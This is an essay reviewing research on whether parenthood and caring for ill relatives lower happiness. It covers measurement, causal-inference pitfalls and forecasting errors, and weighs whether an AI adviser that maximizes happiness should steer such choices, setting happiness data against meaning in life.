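# Parenthood, caregiving and AI that maximizes happiness

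## How happiness is measured and why parents and carers are a puzzle

Subjective well-being is how people say they feel and how they rate their own lives. Psychologists have long collected such reports, and many economists began using them around the turn of the century. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, counted more than 100 economics papers on life satisfaction or happiness from 2001 to 2005, against four from 1991 to 1995. Parents and unpaid carers of ill or ageing relatives are a puzzle for this research. They often report no more happiness than other people, and sometimes less, yet many of them take on the obligation deliberately and stand by that decision.

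Suppose a 41-year-old woman's father has dementia and can no longer live alone. She can move him into her spare room, or find him a care home and visit on Sundays. She expects that living with him would mean less sleep, less money and few free evenings, but she leans towards it anyway. Someone deciding whether to have a first child could list similar drawbacks.

Suppose she asks for advice from an AI system built to raise people's reported happiness. Would it steer her away from taking her father in? If so, would that be a fault in the system or good advice?

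### Three kinds of measure

Much depends on what "happiness" means here, because surveys measure at least three different things under that heading.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which runs in dozens of countries, ask people how satisfied they are, all things considered, "with your life as a whole these days". The General Social Survey in the United States has a similar question, in which people call themselves "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy". Almost everybody is willing to answer, but the same person's answers can vary from one interview to the next. Kahneman and Krueger compared the life satisfaction that 218 Texan women reported in two interviews two weeks apart and found a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Repeat questions about education or earnings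 usually reach about 0.90. They think that passing moods and circumstances explain much of the variation, and that it mostly averages out in large samples.

Experienced affect means the pleasant and unpleasant feelings people report during or soon after particular activities. In the most direct method, participants carry a small device that prompts them several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel. In a cheaper method, they fill in a diary about the previous day. Participants typically rate how happy or how worried they felt during a particular episode, such as the drive to work, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").

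Meaning in life is the sense that one's life, or what one does with it, is worthwhile or has a purpose. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how worthwhile they find the things they do in life.

One person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A new father might rate his life 8 because he has the family he always wanted, rate the things he does 9 for being worthwhile, and rate an evening of crying and laundry 1 out of 6 for enjoyment. *Parenthood and Happiness*, a review comparing popular beliefs about children with the evidence, suggests why this might happen. Life satisfaction involves people comparing what they have with what they hoped for, so simply having children may raise it, while day-to-day happiness is more exposed to the stress of raising them.

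Among 909 employed women in Texas, Kahneman and Krueger found a correlation of only 0.38 between a woman's life satisfaction and the balance of her feelings over one day. Divorced women rated their lives somewhat lower than married women did, but their days were, if anything, slightly more pleasant. Higher income was associated with higher life satisfaction but had hardly any link to how the day felt. These correlations are small, and Kahneman and Krueger call them preliminary, but a system that maximized one measure could give different advice from a system that maximized the other.

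### Where the puzzle came from

Most people expect children to make them happy. According to *Parenthood and Happiness*, about 80 to 90 percent of people in nearly every country surveyed agree that watching children grow up is life's greatest joy. Parents who are still raising children may be less sure. In a British study of 1,500 parents aged 20 to 40, 66 percent of mothers and 41 percent of fathers held this belief.

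In the early 1980s, the American sociologists Norval Glenn and Sara McLanahan used national survey data to test whether parenthood makes people happier later in life, once the hard early years are over. Their sample was 2,465 people aged fifty or over, interviewed between 1973 and 1978, who had no child under 18 at home. They compared those who had had children with those who had not, and found no reliable difference in happiness for either men or women. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Glenn & McLanahan (1981)* gives coefficients of −0.05 for men and +0.02 for women, where 0 means no association.

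In 1982, Glenn and McLanahan turned to marital happiness, which sociologists were commonly finding to be lower among couples with children. Trinity University's *The Impact of Having Children on Marital Satisfactions* reports that 62.8 percent of married parents interviewed for the General Social Survey from 1973 to 2000 called their marriage "very happy", compared with 71.6 percent of married people without children. The gap was about 4 percentage points among husbands and 13 among wives.

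The finding that made the puzzle famous came from a different kind of study, which used the Day Reconstruction Method. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced this method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). In the study, 909 Texan women each divided the previous day into episodes. They recorded when each episode began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom, and then rated a list of feelings from 0 to 6. The average woman listed 14 episodes of about an hour each, according to *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), a University of Michigan press release.

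Kahneman and Krueger later summarized the feelings with two measures. The first, net affect, is the average of three pleasant feelings (happy, warm, enjoying myself) minus the average of six unpleasant ones, such as worried and angry. The second is the share of time in which the strongest feeling was unpleasant. The table shows eight of their nineteen activities.

| Activity | Net affect | Time with an unpleasant feeling strongest |
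|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 4.83 | 4.0% |
| Socializing after work | 4.15 | 7.3% |
| Watching television | 3.65 | 9.5% |
| Cooking | 3.27 | 13.8% |
| Housework | 2.99 | 16.1% |
| Childcare | 2.99 | 19.9% |
| Working | 2.68 | 21.1% |
| Morning commute | 2.09 | 28.7% |

Childcare tied with housework, and only paid work and the two commutes scored lower. The Washington Times (2004) printed a different set of scores from the original study, but the order was much the same. Childcare (3.86 out of 6) was below preparing food and just above housework (3.73).

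Women who describe their children as their greatest joy give childcare only middling ratings. To explain this, Kahneman and Krueger suggest that a general question about childcare reminds people that it is a desirable part of their lives, and that this judgement influences their answers. Some may also feel pressure to give the respectable answer. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of the 2004 study, thought this pressure eased when the question was about one particular evening, because it is terrible to say that one doesn't enjoy one's children, "but admitting that they were a pain last night is quite acceptable".

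The ranking compares activities, not mothers with women who have no children, so it cannot show that having children made anyone less happy. The women were a convenience sample, all in paid work, and each reported on a single day. Childcare was also pleasant on balance, and an unpleasant feeling was the strongest one about a fifth of the time. Housework had the same net affect but a smaller share of unpleasant time, which fits Schwarz's remark to The Washington Times that time with children supplied some of the women's best moments and some of their worst. When the researchers sorted episodes by company instead of activity, time with children ranked below time with friends, relatives and spouses but above time with bosses or alone.

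Research on carers began with their distress. *Relatives of the impaired elderly* (Zarit, Reever and Bach-Peterson, 1980) studied what makes relatives feel burdened. The questionnaire from that work, the Zarit Burden Interview, was meant for people looking after an adult with dementia and became a standard instrument. It originally had 29 questions, but most researchers now use a 22-question version (University of Western Ontario, *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*). In the version that the brain-injury charity Headway distributes (*Burden Interview*), carers answer each question from 0 ("never") to 4 ("nearly always"), for a total between 0 and 88. They report whether they have enough time for themselves, whether they feel angry around their relative, whether their health has suffered, and whether they feel they should be doing more.

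All 22 questions in Zarit's questionnaire concern strain, worry or guilt. A carer who finds the work deeply rewarding and one who is merely untroubled by it can both get the best possible score, 0. People who care for nobody cannot sensibly fill in the form, so a high score cannot show that a carer is worse off than she would have been without that role. Recruitment also skews the results towards distress. Bedard, Pedlar and colleagues (2000), in *Burden in Caregivers of Cognitively Impaired Older Adults Living in the Community*, reviewed 53 studies of burden, 25 of which used Zarit's questionnaire or a derivative. They warn that most researchers recruited whichever carers they could easily find, who tend to be the more distressed ones seeking help.

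Carers can also feel burdened and still find meaning in caring. García-Mochón, Peña-Longobardo and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Burden and Satisfaction in Informal Caregivers*, interviewed 610 carers in two Spanish provinces. The average score fell in the band they label moderate burden, but about 80 percent of the carers said that looking after the person added meaning to their lives. The labels call for some caution, because the same level of burden can be labelled differently elsewhere. The Spanish team counted totals of 56 and over as severe, but they scored each answer from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, which adds 22 points to the total. Their threshold is therefore equivalent to 34 on the 0-to-4 scoring, which Headway's guide calls "mild to moderate".

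Many carers do not feel that they chose the role. For example, a father may have a stroke when one child lives abroad and the family cannot afford a care home, so another relative has to look after him. The Burden Interview includes questions about whether the relative seems to expect care as if the carer were "the only one he or she could depend on", and whether the carer wishes she could leave the job to someone else, but not about whether she had a choice. This matters here because costly commitments are lasting obligations that people deliberately take on although their own well-being may suffer. An average over all carers mixes those who made such a commitment with those who did not choose the role. Unplanned pregnancies make this distinction less clear for parents as well.

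### Telling causes from coincidences

Even a perfect measure of happiness would not show how having children or caring for someone affected it. Suppose children make no difference to life satisfaction. Of 100 adults, 50 have a steady partner and rate their lives 8, and 50 live alone and rate theirs 6. Forty of the first group have children, and ten of the second. Parents then average 7.6 and non-parents 6.4, a gap of 1.2 points that children did not cause. This distortion, which researchers call selection, arises because the people who become parents or carers already differed from those who do not.

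"Non-parents" are an especially awkward comparison group because, as Neal and Neal (2021) point out in *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)*, most studies lump together people who never wanted children, people who wanted them but could not have them, and people who expect to have them later. In the World Database of Happiness' *Study McLanahan & Adams (1989)*, American parents of pre-school children had a higher mean happiness score than non-parents in 1957 (0.42 against 0.33), but by 1976 the lead had almost gone (0.34 against 0.32). The non-parents included both young adults who had not yet started a family and people well past the age for it, so a change in that mix could change the gap even if the effect of having a young child on happiness stayed the same.

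One remedy is to follow people for years and compare each person's answers over time. For example, Ana might rate her life 8 before her child arrives and 7.5 afterwards, while Ben, who has no children, stays at 6. A survey taken after the birth would show Ana 1.5 points above Ben, even though her own rating had fallen by half a point. Statisticians call this method fixed effects, because whatever is fixed about Ana, such as her temperament or upbringing, affects both of her answers and cancels out.

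The method does not cancel out things that change at about the same time as the birth. If Ana's firm also cut her pay that year, the method counts the effect of the pay cut as an effect of the baby. The result also depends on when the "before" reading is taken. Kahneman and Krueger reproduce a chart of 235 German women whose life satisfaction rose in the year before they married and in the first year of marriage, then fell back to where it had been. If a couple have a baby soon after the wedding, a "before" reading from this happier period would make the child look responsible for a decline that would have happened anyway.

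Natural experiments, when available, give better evidence of causation. In these, an outside event pushes people towards or away from a choice for reasons unrelated to how happy they already are. For example, Kahneman and Krueger cite a study by Oreopoulos in which compulsory schooling laws kept some people in school longer whatever their temperament, and the extra years were still associated with higher life satisfaction.

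Suppose a fertility clinic can treat only half the couples who apply and chooses them by lot. Later, 60 percent of the winners and 20 percent of the losers have a child, and average life satisfaction is 7.3 among winners and 7.1 among losers. Winning raised the share of parents by 40 percentage points and average satisfaction by 0.2, so the estimated effect of having a child is 0.2 divided by 0.4, or half a point. This estimate applies only to couples who would have a child if they won but not if they lost, all of whom badly wanted a baby. It also assumes that losing the draw lowers satisfaction only by leaving couples childless, which is doubtful.

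Studies use different scales, so researchers often express differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around the average. In the Spanish survey, women scored 3.64 points higher on burden than comparable men, and the standard deviation was 14.82, so the difference was about 0.25 standard deviations. That is a modest difference. If one woman and one man were picked at random from two groups that far apart, the woman would have the higher burden about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.25 would be half a point.

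The last problem is that the adjustments researchers make to keep comparisons fair can hide part of the effect they are trying to measure. Suppose that taking her father in lowers the life satisfaction of the woman with the spare room by 0.6 points, 0.4 because she cut her working hours and lost income and 0.2 because of broken nights. An analyst who compares carers only with non-carers on the same income will find a loss of just 0.2, even though the lower income was itself a result of the caring. *Children and Marital Happiness*, a study of 1,535 married Americans, shows how easily this could happen with parents. Couples with children spent less time together and were unhappier about money and the division of chores, all of which were associated with less happy marriages. An analyst who holds those things constant will underestimate how much having children lowers marital happiness.

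Researchers sometimes can't be certain whether controlling for a variable makes a comparison more or less accurate. Neal and Neal describe a dataset in which parents scored higher than non-parents on life satisfaction or happiness until other researchers controlled for marital status, after which parents scored lower. If marriage came first and made both children and happiness more likely, the adjusted result is the better guide. But if some of those couples stayed together because they had a child, the adjustment removed part of the benefit of having that child.

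## The view that advice should follow the happiness evidence

If researchers overcame those problems, they might be able to tell the woman with the spare room that taking her father in would probably lower her life satisfaction by half a point for several years. Some economists and psychologists think a good adviser would tell her so and urge her to give it a lot of weight. On their view, living with her father could be worth doing only because of how it would feel to her, to him or to somebody else, and she may well be wrong about that.

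### Why happiness might be the goal behind other goals

In philosophy, hedonism is the theory that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it feels good, and that nothing else makes it better for them in itself. Its best-known defenders are Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. The theory counts quiet feelings as well as thrilling ones, including relief at finding one's father safe in bed. A hedonist need not be selfish. Bentham thought that everybody's pleasure mattered equally, so a hedonist could advise the woman to take her father in for the sake of his happiness even if her own suffered.

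The British economist Richard Layard, in *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science* (2005), argues for something similar by asking why people value what they value. He says health matters because illness hurts and keeps people from things they enjoy, and freedom matters because people without it are miserable. But Layard thinks there is no further reason why feeling good matters, and no need for one. He concludes that happiness is the ultimate goal and that other goals matter because of how they make people feel. This also gives him a way to settle conflicts between goals such as freedom and security, which otherwise have no common scale.

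But Layard's questions can end with an answer other than happiness. The woman might say she wants her father at home "because he's my father" and see nothing to add. A hedonist could reply that she would change her mind if the arrangement made them both wretched for ten years and helped nobody. She probably would, but that shows only that happiness matters a great deal to her. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that simulates a pleasant life is meant to test whether anything else matters too.

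Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist, has a broader idea of what counts as a good feeling. In *Happiness by Design* (2014), he defines happiness as experiences of pleasure and purpose over time. People feel purpose while they are doing things, so a dull hour helping a child with homework can add to a parent's happiness without being fun. Dolan thinks achievements and duties matter because of such experiences, and he distrusts the stories people tell about their lives as a whole. He describes a friend who spent an evening complaining about her boss, her colleagues and her commute, then said she loved working at her company, and he would judge her happiness at work by the daily experiences she complained about.

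An adviser who followed Dolan would therefore ask how the woman would feel during evenings with her father. Layard's later work relies mostly on life satisfaction, so an adviser who followed it would ask how she would rate her life. The Texan data showed that these two measures can give different results.

### How people mispredict their feelings

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued for decades that people often don't know what will make them happy, which would leave room for an adviser to help. They founded the study of affective forecasting, or predicting one's own future feelings. The Happier Lives Institute, which wants donors and governments to use well-being data, reviewed this research in *Affective forecasting* (2022). It found that people are good at predicting whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strong the feeling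 will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list examples of people who made this mistake, including students assigned to an undesirable dormitory and people whose relationships had ended.

People imagining a bad event tend to start with the first day, then adjust too little for the passage of time. They also focus only on the event, although their jobs, friends and meals will later take up much of their attention. Psychologists call this focalism. Finally, they overlook their ability to cope. People who lose something soon find reasons why they didn't want it that much. Gilbert and Wilson call these defences the psychological immune system, and call the failure to allow for them immune neglect.

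*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) tested such predictions among academics at the University of Texas, where assistant professors who are denied tenure, meaning a permanent post, usually have to leave. The researchers wrote to 97 assistant professors who had not yet faced the tenure decision and 123 former ones who had faced it in the previous ten years. The first group predicted how happy they would be at various times after getting or not getting tenure, from 1 ("not happy") to 7 ("very happy"). The second group reported how happy they were at the time. Thirty-three of the first group and 67 of the second gave complete answers.

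| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| 1–5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6–10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6–10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Their predictions for the later years were about right.

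Only seven people in the study had been refused tenure in the previous five years, so the 0.5 is very uncertain. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the real loss could be as large as 1.7 points, which is still less than the professors predicted. The study also compared different people, and the professors who would have been most upset by failure may have worked hardest to avoid it. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked voters in the 1994 Texas governor's election to predict how happy they would be a month after the result, then telephoned them at that point. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted 4.07 and reported 5.33, slightly more than before the election. But the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters.

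Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) raised the most serious challenge in *Accuracy and Artifact*. They suspected that participants misunderstood the question. People asked how happy they will be "in general" after an election might instead describe how they will feel when they think about the election. Researchers then compare that answer with a later report of general happiness that doesn't mention the election.

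Levine and colleagues had students predict, three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, how they would feel just after a win for Barack Obama. Half predicted their happiness in general and half their happiness about the result, and the two groups gave almost identical answers (7.43 and 7.50 out of 9 among his supporters). After he won, predictions correlated at 0.89 with reported feelings among students asked how they felt about the result, but at only 0.30 among those asked how they felt in general. In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who got the "in general" question said they had thought it was about the election.

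Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them and misclassified some of those they included. Still, the 2008 experiment is hard to dismiss, and it matters especially for parents and carers. If people accurately predict how they will feel when an event is on their mind, they may predict fairly well how they will feel caring for a toddler or a father with dementia, who will be on their mind for much of the day.

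In a newer study, *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) conclude that people forecast their everyday feelings reasonably accurately. They asked 209 people in Australia to forecast their feelings, then prompted them nine times a day for a week to record how they actually felt. Forecasts for the next day were too high by about 3 points out of 100 for pleasant feelings and 6 for unpleasant ones, and participants could tell which days would be better or worse than usual. However, when they forecast a whole week, they overestimated their unpleasant feelings by 16 points. The study did not test forecasts over longer periods, such as the years that looking after a parent can take.

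### The focusing illusion

People make a related mistake when they judge whole lives. When they think about one feature of a life, they give it more weight than it has for the person living it. Schkade and Kahneman called this the focusing illusion in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others predicted the rating of a student who shared their values and interests but attended another of the universities.

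The Californians were much happier with their weather, with a gap of 4 points for winter weather. Yet the two groups' satisfaction with their lives differed by no more than 0.01 points. When rating somebody else, students in both regions expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. They were right that people prefer sunshine, but people who live with it seldom think about it when they consider how their lives are going.

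The same thing can happen when people judge their own happiness. Schkade and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

### What this implies about children

A couple thinking about having a child will naturally picture the child, but probably not the commute, meetings and television that will still fill much of their week and feel much as they do now. So if they expect a child to transform their happiness, they may well be disappointed. Gilbert argues in *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006) that the belief that children bring happiness gets passed on whether or not it is true, because a society whose members thought children brought misery would soon die out.

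But the same reasoning applies to people who dread having children. Someone who pictures only the broken nights is also focusing on one part of the life ahead. Gilbert and colleagues found much stronger evidence that people exaggerate the emotional effects of bad events than of good ones. Single students predicted their happiness would be 5.79 out of 7 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships scored between 5.7 and 5.9. Students who had never had a breakup expected to score 3.89 two months after one, but those who had recently had one scored 5.42. Across the paper's first three studies, the average error had an effect size, expressed as a correlation, of about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones.

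This evidence may encourage people to take on obligations, contrary to what some expect of happiness research. The woman with the spare room predicts that she will lose sleep and freedom if she lives with her father, and such predictions tend to be too gloomy. An adviser who follows the evidence might tell her that living with him will be less bad than she fears.

Happier Lives Institute argues, however, that people adapt poorly to conditions that keep demanding their attention, such as depression and chronic pain, and that outsiders underestimate how much harm these conditions do. A baby who wakes every two hours and a man who wanders out of the house at night also demand a lot of attention. Judging whether would-be parents and carers are too hopeful or too fearful therefore requires evidence about parents and carers themselves, not just general findings about forecasting.

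### The argument for an AI adviser

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect that people may turn to AI assistants when they make long-term plans or choose life goals. An assistant could draw on records of far more lives than any friend or doctor has seen. The case for having it advise people on this basis goes as follows:

1. People want to be happy.
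2. They often predict badly what will make them happy.
3. Data on how other people's lives turned out predict it better.
4. So advice based on such data serves people better than leaving them to their own predictions.

Few people would deny that people want to be happy, but the argument may depend on the stronger claim that they try to maximize their happiness. Gilbert and colleagues list raising children among the things people do for that purpose. They offer this as an observation and don't test it. If happiness is only one of the woman's goals, she has good reason to want the data but can't decide what to do from the data alone.

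The evidence that people predict their happiness badly is good for some kinds of event and weak for others. The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose the woman expects to rate her life 4 with her father at home and 7 with him in a care home, when the true figures would be 6 and 6.5. She is right that she would be happier with him in a care home, so if she cares only about her own happiness, her mistake does no harm. But if she would give up one point, and no more, for his sake, she will choose the care home because she expects to lose three points by taking him in, when she would lose only half a point. So people who care about things besides their own happiness can have more use for accurate forecasts than people who don't.

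Studies of illness suggest that other people's experience can be a better guide than imagination. The Happier Lives Institute describes one in which people on kidney dialysis reported an average mood of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, against 0.8 for healthy people. The healthy people thought that their mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis. Similarly, Schkade and Kahneman found that students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a good mood 32 percent of the time, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53 percent.

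Gilbert and three colleagues tested the idea directly in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him predicted more accurately than those who had seen his profile and photograph, although most participants expected the opposite.

This is encouraging for the happiness adviser, but the speed daters heard from women who had met the same man, while no other parent has met the child a couple are going to have. The researchers also decided who got which information, which avoided the selection effects present in ordinary surveys of parents.

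In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know or even imagine what being a parent is like until they are one, and that becoming one may change what they care about most. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, checked whether people predict their happiness less accurately for experiences of this kind. They compared 4 studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of other experiences, with 4,104. The average error was almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.70 standard deviations. Four studies are not many to generalize from, but would-be parents have reason to use happiness data either way, because they have little else to go on if Paul is right and still mispredict their happiness about as much as people usually do if Mathony and Messerli are right.

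*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) partly supports the view's conclusion that such advice serves people. Gabriel points out that people sometimes want things that harm them, and that people with few opportunities may learn to want very little. An AI system that simply gave them what they wanted would repeat these mistakes, so he sees much to recommend in one that promotes their well-being. But his idea of well-being is broad and includes health, relationships and autonomy, which a happiness score might miss. He also notes that something can be in a person's interest without being what she ought to do. The father has interests too, and an adviser who counted only the daughter's happiness would ignore them.

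### Two objections

One objection is that an average is a poor guide to how any one person will fare. Suppose having a child lowers life satisfaction by 0.2 points on average, but the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42 parents in 100 end up more satisfied than they would have been without a child. An adviser who told everybody to stay childless would be wrong about those 42. Mathony and Messerli quote Paul making the related point that people can't tell whether their friends' experience applies to them unless they know which traits make parents happy, and she knew of no well-documented research on this.

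Defenders reply that an average only has to be more accurate than the alternative, which is a guess. Suppose the average for people in her situation typically misses the true effect on her by 1 point, and her own forecast typically misses by 2. If the errors are unrelated and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the average four fifths of the weight and her forecast one fifth. An AI system could also narrow the comparison to people of her age and income with a parent at the same stage of dementia. This is a good reply, but it depends on having those figures, and the more closely an adviser matches people, the fewer matches it finds. The woman also knows things no survey records, such as whether she and her father can get through a meal without arguing.

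The difficulty is smaller for governments. The Happier Lives Institute wrote its review for donors, researchers and policymakers, and Layard is also mostly concerned with public policy. A health service choosing between two programmes for a million people can rely on averages because its overall result will be close to the average, while the woman will get only one result, which may be far from it.

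The other objection is that such advice is paternalistic, interfering with people's choices for their own good. Defenders answer that informing people is different from steering them, because it leaves the decision to them. A surgeon who doesn't mention that an operation fails one time in five, because the patient seems keen on it, is making part of the decision for him. Likewise, they argue, an assistant that knew most people in the woman's position became less satisfied with their lives, and said nothing, would be treating her as unable to handle the facts.

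I think this answers the charge against telling her, but the line is harder to hold in conversation than in principle.

The focusing illusion also affects advice. If asking the dating question before the happiness question could raise the correlation between the answers from 0.12 to 0.66, then an assistant that opens with the expected loss of life satisfaction may make that loss seem larger than it will be in the woman's life, even if it says nothing false and recommends nothing. A careful adviser would ask what she hopes for before giving her any figures, say how uncertain the figures are, and describe the rest of her week as well as the hours with her father.

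### What the view has to show

An adviser is justified in basing advice on happiness data only if the data measure the effects of parenthood or caring, and not just how parents and carers differ from everybody else. The estimates also have to cover years, because a loss of happiness that fades within months calls for different advice from one that lasts. And they have to predict a person's happiness better than she can herself, or at least improve her own forecast when she combines the two. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they became parents or carers won't settle this, since there is some evidence that parents play up the joys of parenthood when reminded of its costs.

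An adviser who tells people to turn down a commitment because it would make them less happy must also show that whatever else they hope to gain or give matters only because of how it affects somebody's feelings, or that it matters too little to make up for the lost happiness.

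## The view that meaning should be counted alongside happiness

Some psychologists and sociologists think parents and carers seem puzzling only because researchers have measured too few things. In their view, the woman with the spare room could lose half a point of life satisfaction by taking her father in and still be better off, because she would find what she does more worthwhile. An adviser who agreed would still rely on people's own reports, but would consider their answers about meaning in life as well as happiness.

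### Pleasant hours and worthwhile hours

The Texan women in the 2004 diary study rated only their feelings, and childcare scored poorly. Mathew White and Paul Dolan repeated the exercise in 2009, but had participants rate their thoughts too. Jarrett (2009), in *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all*, reports that 625 people each divided the previous day into about ten episodes. They rated their feelings during each episode, which gave a score for pleasure, and statements such as that its activities were "worthwhile/meaningful", which gave a score for reward.

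Time with children ranked around the middle of 18 activities for pleasure, far below watching television. For reward, it ranked close behind work, the top activity. White and Dolan concluded that time with children is "relatively 'good time'" once reward is counted. Commuting scored low on both measures, so people were not calling every dull activity rewarding.

*Workshop on Well-Being IV*, Pollock's rough notes on a talk by White, records a slight negative correlation between pleasure and reward across activities. This doesn't show that the two conflict, because, as Pollock points out, the correlation could arise from how people choose what to do. They avoid most things that are neither pleasant nor rewarding, so the unpleasant things they still do tend to be rewarding. The correlation also became slightly positive when White accounted for how long each activity lasted. Like the Texan study,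 this one ranked activities, so it can't show whether parents' days are more rewarding overall than other people's.

### Happy lives and meaningful lives

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 adults three times over a month. Participants rated how happy and how meaningful their lives were as a whole, using their own definitions of both words. The two ratings correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, so people with meaningful lives are usually happy too.

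The researchers then looked for things that went with one rating when they held the other constant. The table gives some of the correlations.

| | With happiness, holding meaning constant | With meaning, holding happiness constant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Being healthy | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Being able to buy what one wants | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Number of bad events in one's life | −0.38 | 0.18 |
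| Trying to help people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Time spent on childcare (parents only) | −0.06 | 0.21 |

Baumeister and colleagues use the last row to explain what they call the parenthood paradox, which is that most people want both to be happy and to have children, although children often reduce happiness. They suggest that people also want meaning, and that the meaning parents gain makes up for the happiness they lose.

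The childcare figures are weaker support for this than they look, because holding meaning constant removes any happiness that parents get from finding their lives meaningful. Helping people in need had a correlation of 0.11 with happiness before this adjustment and −0.06 after it. The adjusted figures for childcare are almost identical to those for helping, so parents who spent more time on childcare were probably slightly happier too, with an unadjusted correlation of around 0.1. The figures also compare parents with one another, so they don't show the effects of becoming a parent.

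Baumeister and colleagues call their results tentative because they tested so many correlations that some would look significant by chance. They also left out a few correlations that didn't fit the general pattern and made little sense to them, so the pattern looks tidier than it was.

The rows for stress and bad events raise a further difficulty. Perhaps meaningful projects are stressful, but Baumeister and colleagues also suggest that people cope with misfortune by finding meaning in it. If so, some of the meaning that carers report may be a way of coping with hardship, and it would be odd for an adviser to recommend hardship for the sake of that meaning.

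### Two recent surveys of parents

Hudde and Jacob (2025), in *Parenthood in Europe*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, using European Social Survey answers from more than 43,000 people in 30 countries. The respondents were aged 18 to 49, according to *Children Give Life Meaning Across All European Countries*, an account of the study by the Institute for Family Studies, an American group that promotes marriage and family life. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and how far they agreed that what they do in life is "valuable and worthwhile" from 1 to 5. Hudde and Jacob compared people who had children at home with people who did not, adjusting for age, education, partnership, religiosity and family background.

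Women with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than other women, while men with children at home were more satisfied than other men. *More Meaning, Less Happiness?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, the University of Cologne, adds that mothers' lower satisfaction is found mainly among women of low socio-economic status. The differences are minimal for better-off women and for men as a whole. Mothers without a partner were significantly less satisfied than mothers with one.

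The results for meaning were much more uniform. Mothers and fathers both reported more of it than people without children, at every age and level of education and in every group of countries. This was true even of mothers without a partner.

Parents in the Nordic countries reported both more satisfaction and more meaning. Mothers' satisfaction was lowest, relative to other women's, in Southern Europe and in Central and Eastern Europe. In DW's *Parents experience greater meaning in life, study confirms* (2025), Jacob credits Nordic childcare, parental leave and financial support. She speculates that these policies also lead people to see children as the whole community's responsibility. She also mentions the smaller gender pay gap and employers who schedule important meetings around family life. These explanations are all plausible, but comparing groups of countries can't show which of them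 matters.

The study's main limitation is that Hudde and Jacob counted people as parents only if children lived in their household. A 48-year-old whose only child has just left for university therefore counts as childless, and so does a divorced father whose children live with their mother. If fathers in that position are unusually unhappy, counting them as childless lowers the average happiness of childless men and makes fatherhood look better than it is.

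Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, asked 5,556 people directly whether they had children. The participants came from China, Greece, Japan, Peru, Poland, Russia, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. These were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. The table shows average scores, then the gap between parents and non-parents adjusted for age, sex, country and relationship status.

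| | Scale | Parents | Non-parents | Adjusted gap | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0–10 | 6.81 | 6.18 | 0.32 | −0.33 to 0.97 |
| Life satisfaction | 1–7 | 4.41 | 4.20 | 0.03 | −0.37 to 0.42 |
| Meaning in life | 1–7 | 4.57 | 4.09 | 0.90 | 0.58 to 1.22 |

Parents scored better than non-parents on nearly everything, but more of them had partners. After the researchers adjusted for this, of the three gaps in the table, only the one in meaning was clearly different from zero.

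Apostolou and colleagues conclude that parenthood makes little or no difference to happiness and life satisfaction. That is a fair reading of their best estimates, but the ranges around them are wide enough that a gap in life satisfaction of 0.3 standard deviations in either direction would still fit the data. They also acknowledge that they did not design the study to show that parents and non-parents are equally happy.

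The size of the gain in meaning is also unclear. The researchers call it small, yet 0.90 is nearly one standard deviation. But when they analysed each country separately, parenthood explained at most 2 percent of the variation in meaning, and the result was statistically significant only in Greece. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the study is better evidence that parents report more meaning than it is of the size of the difference.

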